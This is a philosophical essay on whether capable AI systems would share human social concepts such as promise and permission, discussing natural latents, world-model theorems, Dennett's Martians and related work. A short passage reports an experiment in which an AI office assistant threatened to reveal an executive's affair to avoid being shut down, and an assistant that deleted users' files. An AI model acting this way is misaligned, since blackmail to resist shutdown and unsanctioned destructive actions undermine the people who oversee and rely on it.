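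Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. He calculates that a learner with no prior idea of which groupings have a word would need about two to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what a concept is like. This is good evidence that people share such expectations, but weaker evidence that a learner built differently would share them, because people also have similar brains.

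He acknowledged in 2022 that the mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents. He also acknowledged that it relied on probabilities and could not handle mathematical concepts such as a group, which he regards as clearly natural. Some social concepts may raise a similar difficulty. Many people would say that a promise still binds after everyone has forgotten it, even though it no longer carries information to anybody.

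Even natural concepts can have blurred edges. Wentworth said on AXRP that a whale belongs with the mammals but is also on the edge of the group we call fish. Grouping it with fish is more useful for studying its body shape, and grouping it with mammals is more useful for studying its genes or metabolism. Two systems could agree on the typical cases of a concept and still disagree about the marginal ones. Such disagreement may matter less for whales than for promises and consent, since people's disputes about promises and consent are often about marginal cases.

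*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one learner's concept must carry over to another. In the paper, two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different hidden variables to make them. Each learner's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that the two parts of the world are independent given its value. The loan calculation made the same assumption about the ten behaviours. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work out its value from either part of the world alone.

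A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about those in a distant one. Natural latents do not always exist, and when they do, they are usually approximate.

For a promise to repay, the two parts of the world could be what the borrower does and what the lender does. Redundancy would require each person's conduct to reveal whether there was a promise. Often it doesn't, since a polite lender may never mention the money. The theorems allow for such imperfections, but the guarantee gets weaker. Wentworth and Lorell measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their worked example, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once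 Bob's is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

Suppose that the mediation is perfect and that each person's conduct makes us 95 per cent sure whether there was a promise. The redundancy error is then about 0.29 bits, and Bob's variable could leave up to 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the promise. This is a poor guarantee, because there is at most one bit of uncertainty to begin with. If either person's conduct could make us 99 per cent sure, the limit would fall to about 0.16 bits. More evidence from each person therefore helps a lot, and a long correspondence would give a better guarantee than a handful of yes-or-no facts.

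Even when both conditions hold perfectly, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's, but not that the translation is short. The proof allows Bob's hidden variable to be the complete record of one part of the world. If he used an unsorted record of everything the borrower did, the theorem would still apply, although Bob would have no concept of a promise. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the view Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky, that a translation exists but is very long.

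Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that can do the mediating, so they expect that systems with a bottleneck between input and prediction will often represent it. They present this as an intuition, without proof. Their reasoning resembles the argument from the loan, but with a narrow channel in place of a small number of parameters.

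Wentworth points out that optimal behaviour alone does not guarantee such compact variables, or any recognisable structure, because a system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt everything on the way out. He expects structure to arise because training tends to find strategies that still work when the data or the system's parameters change a little. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a possibly related finding that neural networks can memorise images made of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do this than to learn to classify real images. So training seems to find real regularities more easily than arbitrary ones. Measurements inside models can help to show whether the regularities it finds in human conduct are the ones people have words for.

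### What capable agents must learn

The argument so far concerns systems that predict, but a related result holds for systems that act. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, at least two actions are available, and the agent can observe the complete state. A goal consists of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, so δ is the largest fraction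 by which it may fall short of the best.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

They obtain the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. You could use much the same method to find out how often someone thinks a bent coin lands heads. If she would rather bet on at least 60 heads in 100 tosses than on fewer than 60, but would rather bet on fewer than 70 than on at least 70, she presumably thinks the coin lands heads about 65 per cent of the time. A competent agent's choices must reflect the true probabilities, or it would fail too often.

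Suppose the agent's success rate is within 10 per cent of the best possible and *P* is one half. The estimate is then within about 0.11 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and within about 0.03 if it can handle goals of 500. The result is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is only 0.01, the possible error at 50 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent may be generally competent without having learned much about unusual events. In social life these might include betrayals and lawsuits, where a misunderstanding can do the most harm.

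The theorem gives no useful bound for single-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without having learned any of these probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

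Several of the assumptions fit human affairs badly. People's beliefs and intentions cannot be observed directly, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe, and to somewhat less general agents. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also fits badly, because someone who has insulted his sister cannot return to a state in which he never did.

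More importantly, the world model in the theorem need not describe the world in human terms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous. Here it means only an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The researchers choose the states and define the goals in terms of them. Richens and colleagues say that they recover how the environment actually behaves, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. They also don't claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

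A competent agent would have to know how particles move if the researchers described the dinner in terms of particles, and how promises and apologies lead to one another if they described it in those terms. But in the second case, the agent could meet the theorem's conditions only if it could already pursue goals such as "be released from the promise before Saturday", which assumes much of what we wanted to find out. The result is still useful because people do give assistants goals of that kind. If an assistant can reliably achieve them over many steps, it must at least track promises, however it represents them.

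### Dennett's Martians

Dennett developed an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick into a story about a predictor that uses no human terms. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see the activity on Wall Street as clouds of particles and calculate, days in advance, which ink marks will record the market's closing price. They never treat anyone as having beliefs. If we are believers only because it helps to treat us that way, then from the Martians' point of view it seems that we are not believers.

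Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict the movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

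He then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they observe the same telephone call. Mrs Gardner asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by working out an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that keeps the car from hitting another vehicle at a junction five miles away. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

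The comparison of effort is a good argument for the resource reading, because the human used one side of a short conversation and the Martian needed the physics of several miles of road. It is a weaker argument that predicting people without the concepts is impossible, since the Martian also predicted correctly.

A critic can ask what the Martians miss if they can predict every event. Dennett's answer appeals to what would have happened if the broker had used other words. But beings with unlimited computing power could work that out too, one possible utterance at a time. They would still miss the pattern if they never compared the results. If they did compare them, and noticed that a huge variety of sounds all have the same effect on the market, they would have begun to sort those sounds into a category, which is at least the beginning of a concept of an order for shares. So Martians who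 see the pattern are less clear examples of minds without our concepts.

Another worry is that Dennett attributes beliefs too readily. For him, anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts is a believer. He excludes a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know, but he counts a thermostat as a believer, though an extreme case. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, on which we may attribute beliefs and desires only where doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. People easily meet this standard. For example, brokers order shares in many ways that have little in common physically, and an account of what the brokers want and believe unifies them.

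Philosophers have also disagreed about whether the patterns are real or only useful. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett describing an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can hardly do without talk of them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett remarks that when he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously fictions and others that they are obviously real. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) takes a middle view, that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. The prediction argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a learner with limited resources benefits from a useful approximation whether or not it describes something real.

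Dennett pointed out a serious flaw in the story. The Martian competes against a human, and so treats that human as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. It is hard to explain why the Martian would see this human as an agent but not the others. Dennett suggests that the human might disguise himself as a Martian, but he thinks this would obscure the real lesson. The Martians observe, theorise and communicate, so they must regard themselves and one another as agents. They must therefore have the concept of an agent, even if they fail to apply it to us.

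Dennett's point is a good one about Martians who talk to each other and make bets, but it is less convincing for AI, because a machine can make predictions without regarding itself as anything. A weather-forecasting program, for example, has no opponents and no view of its own activity. To extend Dennett's conclusion to an AI system, we would need a separate reason to think that the system treats itself or others as agents.

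### A predictor that uses quantum field theory

In online discussions, alignment researchers have described an AI version of the Martians that predicts people using quantum field theory, the physics of the most basic known constituents of matter. Such a system could take an exam without thinking about what the questions mean. It would calculate how the examiner's body would respond to each possible answer, then give the one that would get the highest mark. It could hold a conversation in a similar way, by calculating the effects of each sound it might make.

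One argument that lacking human concepts matters is that such a system is guaranteed to act as well as one with those concepts only while there is a human to predict. Suppose a person rates the assistant's messages during training, and the system predicts every rating correctly. It could do this equally well by calculating the movements of the rater's hand or the electrical state of the computer that stores the scores.

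Now the assistant has to send the message about Saturday's dinner, and nobody will ever check it. The user's approval is hypothetical and no longer corresponds to any physical event that will take place. The system has to rely on some internal stand-in for his approval, and its training did not distinguish between stand-ins that gave the same answers whenever a rater was present. A system that thinks in terms of people and their approval might naturally extend these ideas to someone who is absent, but one that thinks in terms of quantum fields has no obvious reason to extend its calculations in the same direction.

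Those who doubt the objection have suggested that a person could always be present, but this would hardly be practical for an assistant that sends messages for millions of users. They also point out that developers test a model on data kept out of its training, but that data normally comes from the same process, with the same raters and computers, so a system that relied on the wrong stand-in would pass. A better reply is that training would give the system a lot of practice at extracting people's opinions from its physical calculations, so it might become good at this. Another is that the example depends on the system's near-omniscience as well as its strange concepts. If the system did not know the computer's electrical state, it could not mistake that state for the user's approval.

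Everyone in the discussion accepts that the calculation is not feasible. A model trained on text faces a more basic obstacle, because it lacks the data the Martians start from and could not take their route even with unlimited computing power. A letter contains a great deal about what its writer wants, believes and resents, but almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in the writer's body. The telephone theorem applies here too, since noise has destroyed nearly all of that physical detail by the time the letter reaches anyone.

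In a language model, then, the more realistic alternative to human concepts is an unfamiliar set of concepts somewhere between those of physics and our own. The objection about absent people applies to that as well. Raters might never detect that a model's concept of hurt covers only visible distress, for example, because they too respond to what they notice. The written record offers some protection, because novels contain many lies that no character discovers, and narrators and readers often condemn them. A system with the narrower concept would predict those condemnations badly.

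### Aims, mistakes and what people say about themselves

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has raised a different problem for the claim that predictors will represent people's aims. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Suppose the user often accepts his sister's invitations and then cancels. He may want to see her but keep overestimating his energy, or he may be politely avoiding her. He could even want the exact opposite of what he brings about and always choose the worst way to get it. All three explanations can fit everything he does.

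Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that we cannot work out a person's preferences by choosing the simplest account of her behavior. An account on which she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does is about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Armstrong thinks that even a complete physical description of her brain would not settle what she prefers, because preferences are an interpretation of a system and not a fact that an observer can read off it. The observer also needs assumptions, or examples that someone has already labelled. People seldom notice that they rely on such assumptions because they share most of them.

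He illustrates the problem with an alien who studies humans. She concludes that people express their true preferences in public when they are emotional, and that calm private remarks are mere politeness. Her evidence is that people praise the powerful in public and go out of their way to serve them, and mock them only in private. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she will interpret this as more politeness.

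If Armstrong is right, the prediction argument's conclusion is too strong. A system can predict the user's cancellations without dividing their causes into aims and mistakes as we do. That division matters for several of the core social concepts. Whether the sister should blame her brother depends on whether he forgot the dinner or never meant to come, and an apology that fits one case would not fit the other.

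A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* responded to Yudkowsky's doubts about concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. The commenter argued that people behave enough like agents that assuming they pursue certain goals is a computationally efficient way to predict them. An efficient predictor of anything that people strongly influence should therefore contain their values as "somewhat explicit variables". Another commenter objected that what people actually pursue is often very different from the values they profess.

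Lucius Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would also represent the values people profess. People use these values to model themselves, and their models of themselves affect what they do, even when they fail to live up to the values. He compared this to predicting students' errors on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the correct answer. Likewise, if someone keeps trying and failing to explain what she would value on reflection, her next attempt is easier to predict if you know what she is trying to say.

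Human text cannot prove that people's descriptions of themselves are correct. Armstrong could say that the descriptions are only more behaviour, which an alien can misinterpret like the rest, and this is true. But a language model has to predict the descriptions whether they are correct or not. People say that they forgot, that they meant well, that they lost their temper or that they have always hated these dinners, and others accept or reject these claims in fairly regular ways. To predict all this, a model has to represent the distinction between aims and mistakes as people draw it, even if nothing in a person's brain determines where the line should be. The sister will write her brother a very different letter if she decides that he forgot than if she decides that he never meant to come.

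## Acting among people: instructions, promises and money

A system that only predicts the sister's letter leaves her life as it was. An assistant that writes to her may commit its user to another evening or spend his money. The second main argument for social concepts starts from what a system has to do in order to act among people:

1. To carry out open-ended tasks among people, a system must follow loosely worded instructions, make and keep arrangements, pay for things, ask permission, and answer for what it has said.
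2. These actions succeed only if people take them in the right way. Forty pounds sent to the sister could be a repayment, a present or an insult.
3. How people take them depends on circumstances too varied for anyone to list in advance.
4. A system can cope with such varied circumstances only if it has concepts such as promise, permission and blame.

The argument concludes that any system that reliably carries out open-ended tasks among people has these concepts. It starts from the system's success, so unlike the prediction argument, it needs no premise about what training produces. The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because a system that has only learned how people usually react might succeed at many of these tasks. The dinner example helps to show how much such a system could do.

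### The dinner, step by step

The user has asked the assistant to get him out of Saturday's dinner without hurting his sister's feelings. At each step of this task, tracking is enough for the ordinary case, but a slightly unusual case requires mastery.

| Step | Ordinary case, where tracking is enough | Unusual case, where the assistant needs mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the instruction | Most users who ask this want a short, polite message | He would rather go than let her find out his real reason |
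| Find out what he agreed to | People who write "I'd love to" usually turn up | He wrote "I'll try", and she took it as a yes |
| Get permission | Users tend to object if an assistant writes to relatives unasked | He lets it write to her about dates, but has said nothing about his health |
| Ask her to release him | Early notice and a warm tone usually bring a friendly answer | She answers "Do what you like" |
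| Offer another date | A new date usually softens a refusal | His boss asks for the same evening before she has replied |
| Settle the cost | Guests who cancel late often offer to pay | She has paid a cook for his place, but might find an offer of money cold |
| Answer for the message | An apology usually ends a complaint | She says he promised her Sunday, and he says he never did |

In unusual cases, knowing what people usually do doesn't settle what the assistant should do. When the boss asks for the same evening, an assistant that only tracks what people usually do might have learned that users tend to put their boss before their sister, and accept the meeting without recognizing that the user's offer to his sister is still open. If she says yes an hour later, he will have promised the evening twice. To avoid this, the assistant has to work out that he should withdraw the offer before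 the meeting is accepted.

Money between relatives is difficult for another reason. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), how people treat strangers depends on general norms, while how they treat family and friends depends on the history of the particular relationship. Friends may take turns to pay for dinner, and in a pub it matters who bought the last round. The assistant can't work out whose turn it is from statistics about brothers and sisters in general, but it could from a record of past payments, so this is still tracking. It needs mastery to see that paying the sister for his place might mean treating her dinner as something she was selling.

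An assistant could avoid many hard cases by asking the user, but it would have to recognise which cases are hard, because an assistant that asks about everything is useless. It might learn when to ask from users' complaints, but that would be tracking again. More tracking could probably cover any single case in the right-hand column, so the argument depends on there being no end to such cases.

The last step most clearly requires mastery, because mastery includes being able to explain and correct one's use of a concept. But other people partly determine whether the assistant itself is held to its words. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a tool people use to settle practical questions about an entity's obligations, rather than as a fact to be discovered about the entity. On this view, people could decide that only the user is responsible for the message, however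 well the assistant understands what it wrote.

### An apprentice in the office

Mumford (2026) applies the argument to office work in *AIs and Humans with Agency*. He thinks that an AI working with people needs to understand that its colleagues have their own thoughts, plans and emotions, and that it can only make plans jointly with them. Children begin to manage this at about four or five, when they start to play cooperatively, but they don't plan as adults do until adolescence. Mumford therefore expects a successful AI office assistant to start as an apprentice, learning its colleagues' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes. He warns that an AI may be able to answer questions about society from its vast reading without having learned its own place in it.

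He supports this with some early failures. An assistant called OpenClaw, which people gave access to all their devices, was mostly helpful but sometimes deleted important files or answered emails in the wrong tone. Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and an employee asked it, as a joke, for a cube of solid tungsten. Claude assumed that many employees would want one, ordered a supply, and ran out of money when they didn't sell. In another Anthropic experiment, when an AI office assistant learned that the chief executive was having an affair and planned to turn the assistant off, it threatened to reveal the affair.

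The vending machine case is a fair example of poor social understanding, since the system missed a joke. The blackmail case isn't, because a blackmailer has to know that the victim wants to keep a secret and will understand a message as a threat. That assistant seems to have understood its situation quite well, so its failure is relevant to the question of guidance instead.

Mumford's comparison with childhood is also weaker than it looks. Children learn social concepts slowly, but unlike an AI, they cannot read a library first. An assistant would still have to learn facts about particular people on the job, such as that one colleague hates surprises and another never reads to the end of an email, because no library contains them. But it could learn them using concepts it already had from text.

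### Embodiment and shared morality

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, draws the much stronger conclusion that any AI with general intelligence will share our moral foundations. He expects the values of such systems to vary about as much as human values do. He argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks constraints on real systems will rule it out in practice.

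Cruz's argument begins with embodied cognition, a research programme that studies thinking as something brain, body and surroundings do together. A leech's nervous system, for example, produces proper swimming only when it gets feedback from the water. Cruz infers that an AI able to cope with open-ended situations will need a body, or at least a simulated one in a virtual world. It will then live under the same conditions as we do, where resources are limited, individuals do best by working together, and the world is already full of tools, shared knowledge and culture. Cruz thinks human morality develops from these conditions, and that an embodied AI will therefore develop a moral outlook too.

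Since 2019, language models have taken on a good deal of open-ended work without bodies, which makes the first half of the argument less convincing. But the conclusion depends mainly on the step from shared conditions to a shared moral outlook. Cruz writes that when two agents need the same resource, they may fight, one may deceive the other, they may divide it, or one may change its goal, and that in every case each agent has to take the other into account. This is a good reason to expect an embodied AI to have the concept of an agent, and probably that of deception, but not to expect it to prefer dividing the resource to deceiving the other agent.

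Cruz grants that sharing our moral foundations would not make an AI act well, just as it doesn't make people act well. His argument therefore supports the claim that an AI would have social concepts, and to some extent share ours, because it would need them for the same problems we face. It does little to show that the AI would value fairness.

Cruz's case for shared values also relies on what people would be willing to call intelligent. He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, above bonobos and dolphins, because dogs are so at home in our social world. He says an AI whose goals were too far from ours would not seem intelligent to us. People can use the word this way, but a system that outmanoeuvred them would be no less dangerous, whatever they called it. Cruz also says that an individual able to satisfy all its desires alone would not need shared values. An AI powerful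 enough to ignore us would be close to that position, and it is the kind that worries Bostrom.

### Telling an agent what you want

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Simple signals are enough to align simple values, as when someone turns a dial to set a room's temperature. But LaCroix thinks complex values in complex surroundings require something like natural language.

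LaCroix treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). He blames this trouble on unequal information rather than the usual explanation, conflicting aims, for two reasons. First, conflicting aims do not always cause trouble. In a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done. Second, trouble can arise without any conflict. Suppose one player picks a number, and both players win if the other guesses it. They want the same thing, but they will usually lose because the guesser doesn't know the number.

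Language is well suited to fixing this because people can combine words into new sentences and be as specific as they like. The user and the assistant might both want to spare his sister's feelings and still fail, because only the user knows that she minds late excuses more than refusals. He can tell the assistant this in one sentence. Learning it by watching him might take the assistant years, and LaCroix points out that many different aims could explain the same behaviour.

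The argument depends on alignment being mainly a problem of information. The perfect contract works only if the principal can offer rewards or threaten penalties that matter to the agent. An AI that could escape every penalty would not be under its owner's control, however much the owner knew. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation and that language alone is not enough for alignment, but he probably underestimates how much conflicting aims matter.

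His argument is the best support for the idea that an AI would share our concepts. "Don't hurt my sister" conveys what the user wants only if the user and the assistant mean roughly the same thing by "hurt". The argument doesn't show that every capable AI will share our concepts, because one that didn't could simply be misaligned. It also doesn't show that an AI that understood the instruction would care about it.

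LaCroix doubts that language models provide the communication he has in mind. He sides with Bender and Koller, calling the models' output literally meaningless, and thinks people project meaning onto it. But he says a merely functional understanding would be enough to solve certain alignment problems caused by unequal information. If so, an assistant that always gives the sister early notice after being told once about late excuses has done what his argument requires, whether or not its words mean anything.

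### Completing learned patterns

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people decide how to act by completing patterns learned from the surrounding culture. In effect, they answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Many people deny that language models understand anything, on the grounds that they only complete patterns, but in this theory people do much the same.

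They illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples. A network that works like a language model takes the scene and these memories and predicts that she will eat the apple, so she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely prediction changes, and she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and affect many more situations. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she needs no memory to know not to eat it, because the network already contains that knowledge.

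Leibo and colleagues build their account of norms from the same materials. A convention is behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, one that holds even among strangers, encourages it. This account resembles the view of Hart's observer, who thinks only of the risk of punishment, but improves on it by covering the man who bribed the police. He runs no risk himself, but he still does what his community generally condemns. Bystanders also learn from sanctions. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns something about what people expect of that role, even though the prime minister never hears it.

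If human social competence consists in completing patterns, as the theory holds, then the fact that an assistant only completes patterns is not by itself a reason to deny that it has social concepts. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people. Leibo and colleagues' main argument for the theory is that it explains the same facts as theories in which people maximise a reward, but with fewer assumptions.

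However, the theory is not independent evidence that training produces social concepts. Leibo and colleagues start with a network that has already absorbed a culture, and they say their approach explains less about how people reach that state. For Alice to leave the apple for Bob, her network must already represent how a friend's request bears on what she should do, and the theory doesn't explain how it came to do so.

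The theory also raises a problem for the definition of mastery, which includes being able to explain one's use of a concept. People follow many norms they can't state, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues also describe expert Hadza bow makers who hunt successfully but don't know some of the trade-offs in their bows' design. Most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". If people can be competent without good explanations, it would be unfair to demand better ones from machines.

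A model trained on a culture's writings should complete most patterns the way members of that culture do. Leibo and colleagues recall a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside, and it seemed hard to specify in advance what to do with every object. A language model has already learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone.

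The theory does not predict that people and machines will value the same things. Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together through norms and institutions for resolving conflicts, even when their members deeply disagree about values. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) takes a similar view and changes the question from how to align AI with human values to "How can we live together?"

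### Practices and their standards

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) argues that much of a good human life consists of practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, that people do not pursue for the sake of a separate goal. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing good mathematics, and friends deepen a friendship by being good friends. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

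Grietzer takes the example of mathematics from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of many other kinds. On this view, a practice can have its own standard of excellence only if doing excellent work is normally also roughly the best way, within the practice, to bring about more of it. Scientists, for instance, can work together on science only because they mostly try to persuade one another with good research, rather than spread what they believe is true through fraud, threats and bribery.

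Grietzer also claims that such standards quickly lose their meaning outside the practice. Suppose you think Aristotle's achievements are the greatest in philosophy. Should you then want to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece to produce more achievements like his? Grietzer thinks questions like this have only arbitrary answers. Someone trying to do good philosophy never has to face them, but a system trying to maximise total philosophical excellence does.

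This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could turn friendship or philosophy into a quantity for an AI to maximise. But it doesn't show that only participants can understand a practice. A historian can recognise an important proof without doing any mathematics, just as the anthropologist at the traffic light understands a rule she doesn't accept. The essay therefore offers little evidence about whether an AI would have or share our concepts, though it makes a better case about how an AI should value the things those concepts describe.

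For qualities such as honesty, Grietzer proposes a decision rule. The agent scores each possible action for honesty, then adds a second score for how honest it expects its later actions to be. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the limits are ten and three, and the assistant is choosing what to tell the sister. A truthful message scores nine, and an invented illness scores two. Even if the lie led to years of honest dealings, the second score could add only three points, so the assistant tells the truth. But it could choose a slightly evasive message that scores eight if this raised the second score by two.

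Grietzer admits that it is hard to say where a practice ends. An AI mathematician may still be doing mathematics when it searches for new papers, but is it doing mathematics when it takes over the planet to get more computing power? Grietzer answers that an agent should pursue every practice kindly, honestly and respectfully. This gives developers a goal. To show that they could reach it, Grietzer argues that training would tend to preserve such values, because an honest act that makes further honesty easier also reinforces the habit. That is plausible for an assistant whose honesty earns it trust, but it would fail wherever dishonesty earns higher rewards. The argument also doesn't imply that a system will come to value friendship simply because it works among friends.

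### Trading programs and route planners

Some systems act in human affairs every day with no social concepts. A trading program handles money and makes binding trades in shares, which exist only because people treat certain records as ownership. But it only has to process the price, the quantity and whether to buy or sell. People decided in advance that a message in a certain format counts as an offer, and if the program mistakenly offers a hundred times the right price, people decide whether the sale should stand.

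Route planners with accurate maps rarely send drivers the wrong way up a one-way street. A planner can store such a street as a connection that runs in one direction only. It need not distinguish a road closed by law from one blocked by a landslide, though the difference might matter a great deal to a driver taking an injured child to hospital, who might still be able to drive down the first.

These programs are counterexamples to the simple claim that anything that acts among people must have social concepts. They don't refute the argument from action, because that argument concerns open-ended tasks. Cruz sets special-purpose devices aside, and Mumford observes that, until recently, the only AI systems that did much acting were game players and industrial robots. But it then matters how general a system has to be before the argument applies.

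The restaurant's owner might let the booking software charge a deposit and keep the money if nobody turns up. A guest might then write that she missed her booking because her child fell ill. The programmers could add a rule about illness, but they would soon need others about how much notice guests gave, whether they had cancelled before, and whether the restaurant filled the table anyway. Twenty such yes-or-no circumstances have over a million combinations. LaCroix gives this kind of rapid growth in combinations as a reason why early AI, which relied on hand-written rules, worked only for simple tasks. The owner could instead pass every complaint to a manager, but either way people are still supplying the concept of a fair excuse.

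The argument begins to apply when the system has to decide for itself what a new case counts as. Whether it applies depends less on the system's intelligence than on how much interpretation people leave to it. A chess program that beats every human needs no concept of a promise, but a much less impressive system that settles complaints on its own may need one. The change can also be gradual. An assistant that manages a calendar might need to master the concept of permission but never face a hard question about consent.

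People can also reduce how much a system needs to understand by changing how they deal with one another. Mumford remarks that we adapt our lives to each new invention. If everyone accepted a standard button for declining an invitation and proposing another date, an assistant could get its user out of a dinner with very little understanding of promises. It would need to understand much more to explain the decision if the user's sister called to ask about it.

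## The comparison with philosophical zombies

The concept-lacking duplicate has no social concepts, yet without the help of standard buttons it handles invitations, quarrels and bargains, as people actually conduct them, as well as a competent person does. One objection is that the duplicate resembles a philosophical zombie and makes no more sense than one. The objection needs care, because philosophers who argue from zombies think that zombies do make sense.

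### Chalmers's argument and Dennett's reply

A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person and behaves identically. It smells roasting coffee and says how much it loves the smell, but it has no experience of the smell or of anything else. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. The philosopher David Chalmers uses them to argue against physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the simplest version of the argument:

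1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. Therefore zombies are possible.

If zombies are possible, the physical facts about a person do not settle whether she is conscious, so consciousness is not physical. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that God has created the whole physical universe, and asked whether he must do anything more for there to be consciousness. A physicalist has to say no, and anyone who thinks a world of zombies is possible will say yes.

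In this argument, something is "conceivable" if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, so failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. Someone who hasn't seen the proof might imagine that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is an exact fraction, but the proof rules this out. Chalmers finds no contradiction in the description of a zombie, though he recognises that this impression might be wrong. He supports it with an imagined case in which tiny people disable your brain and do the work of your neurons, one person to each neuron, sending the signals by mobile phone. He claims only that it is an open question whether this system would be conscious. If the question is open for tiny people, he sees no reason why it should be settled when neurons do the same job.

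Many philosophers accept the first premise and reject the second. They often compare consciousness to water. Reasoning alone could not have shown that water is H₂O, but since it is, it could not have been anything else. If conscious states are brain states in the same way, zombies are conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that his opponents must either accept his conclusion or hold that consciousness comes from an inner nature of matter that physics leaves out.

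Other critics say we can equally conceive of anti-zombies, duplicates of ourselves that the physical facts alone make conscious. Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because the same physical facts would then be both enough and not enough for consciousness. So conceivability might be a poor guide to possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most promising reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable.

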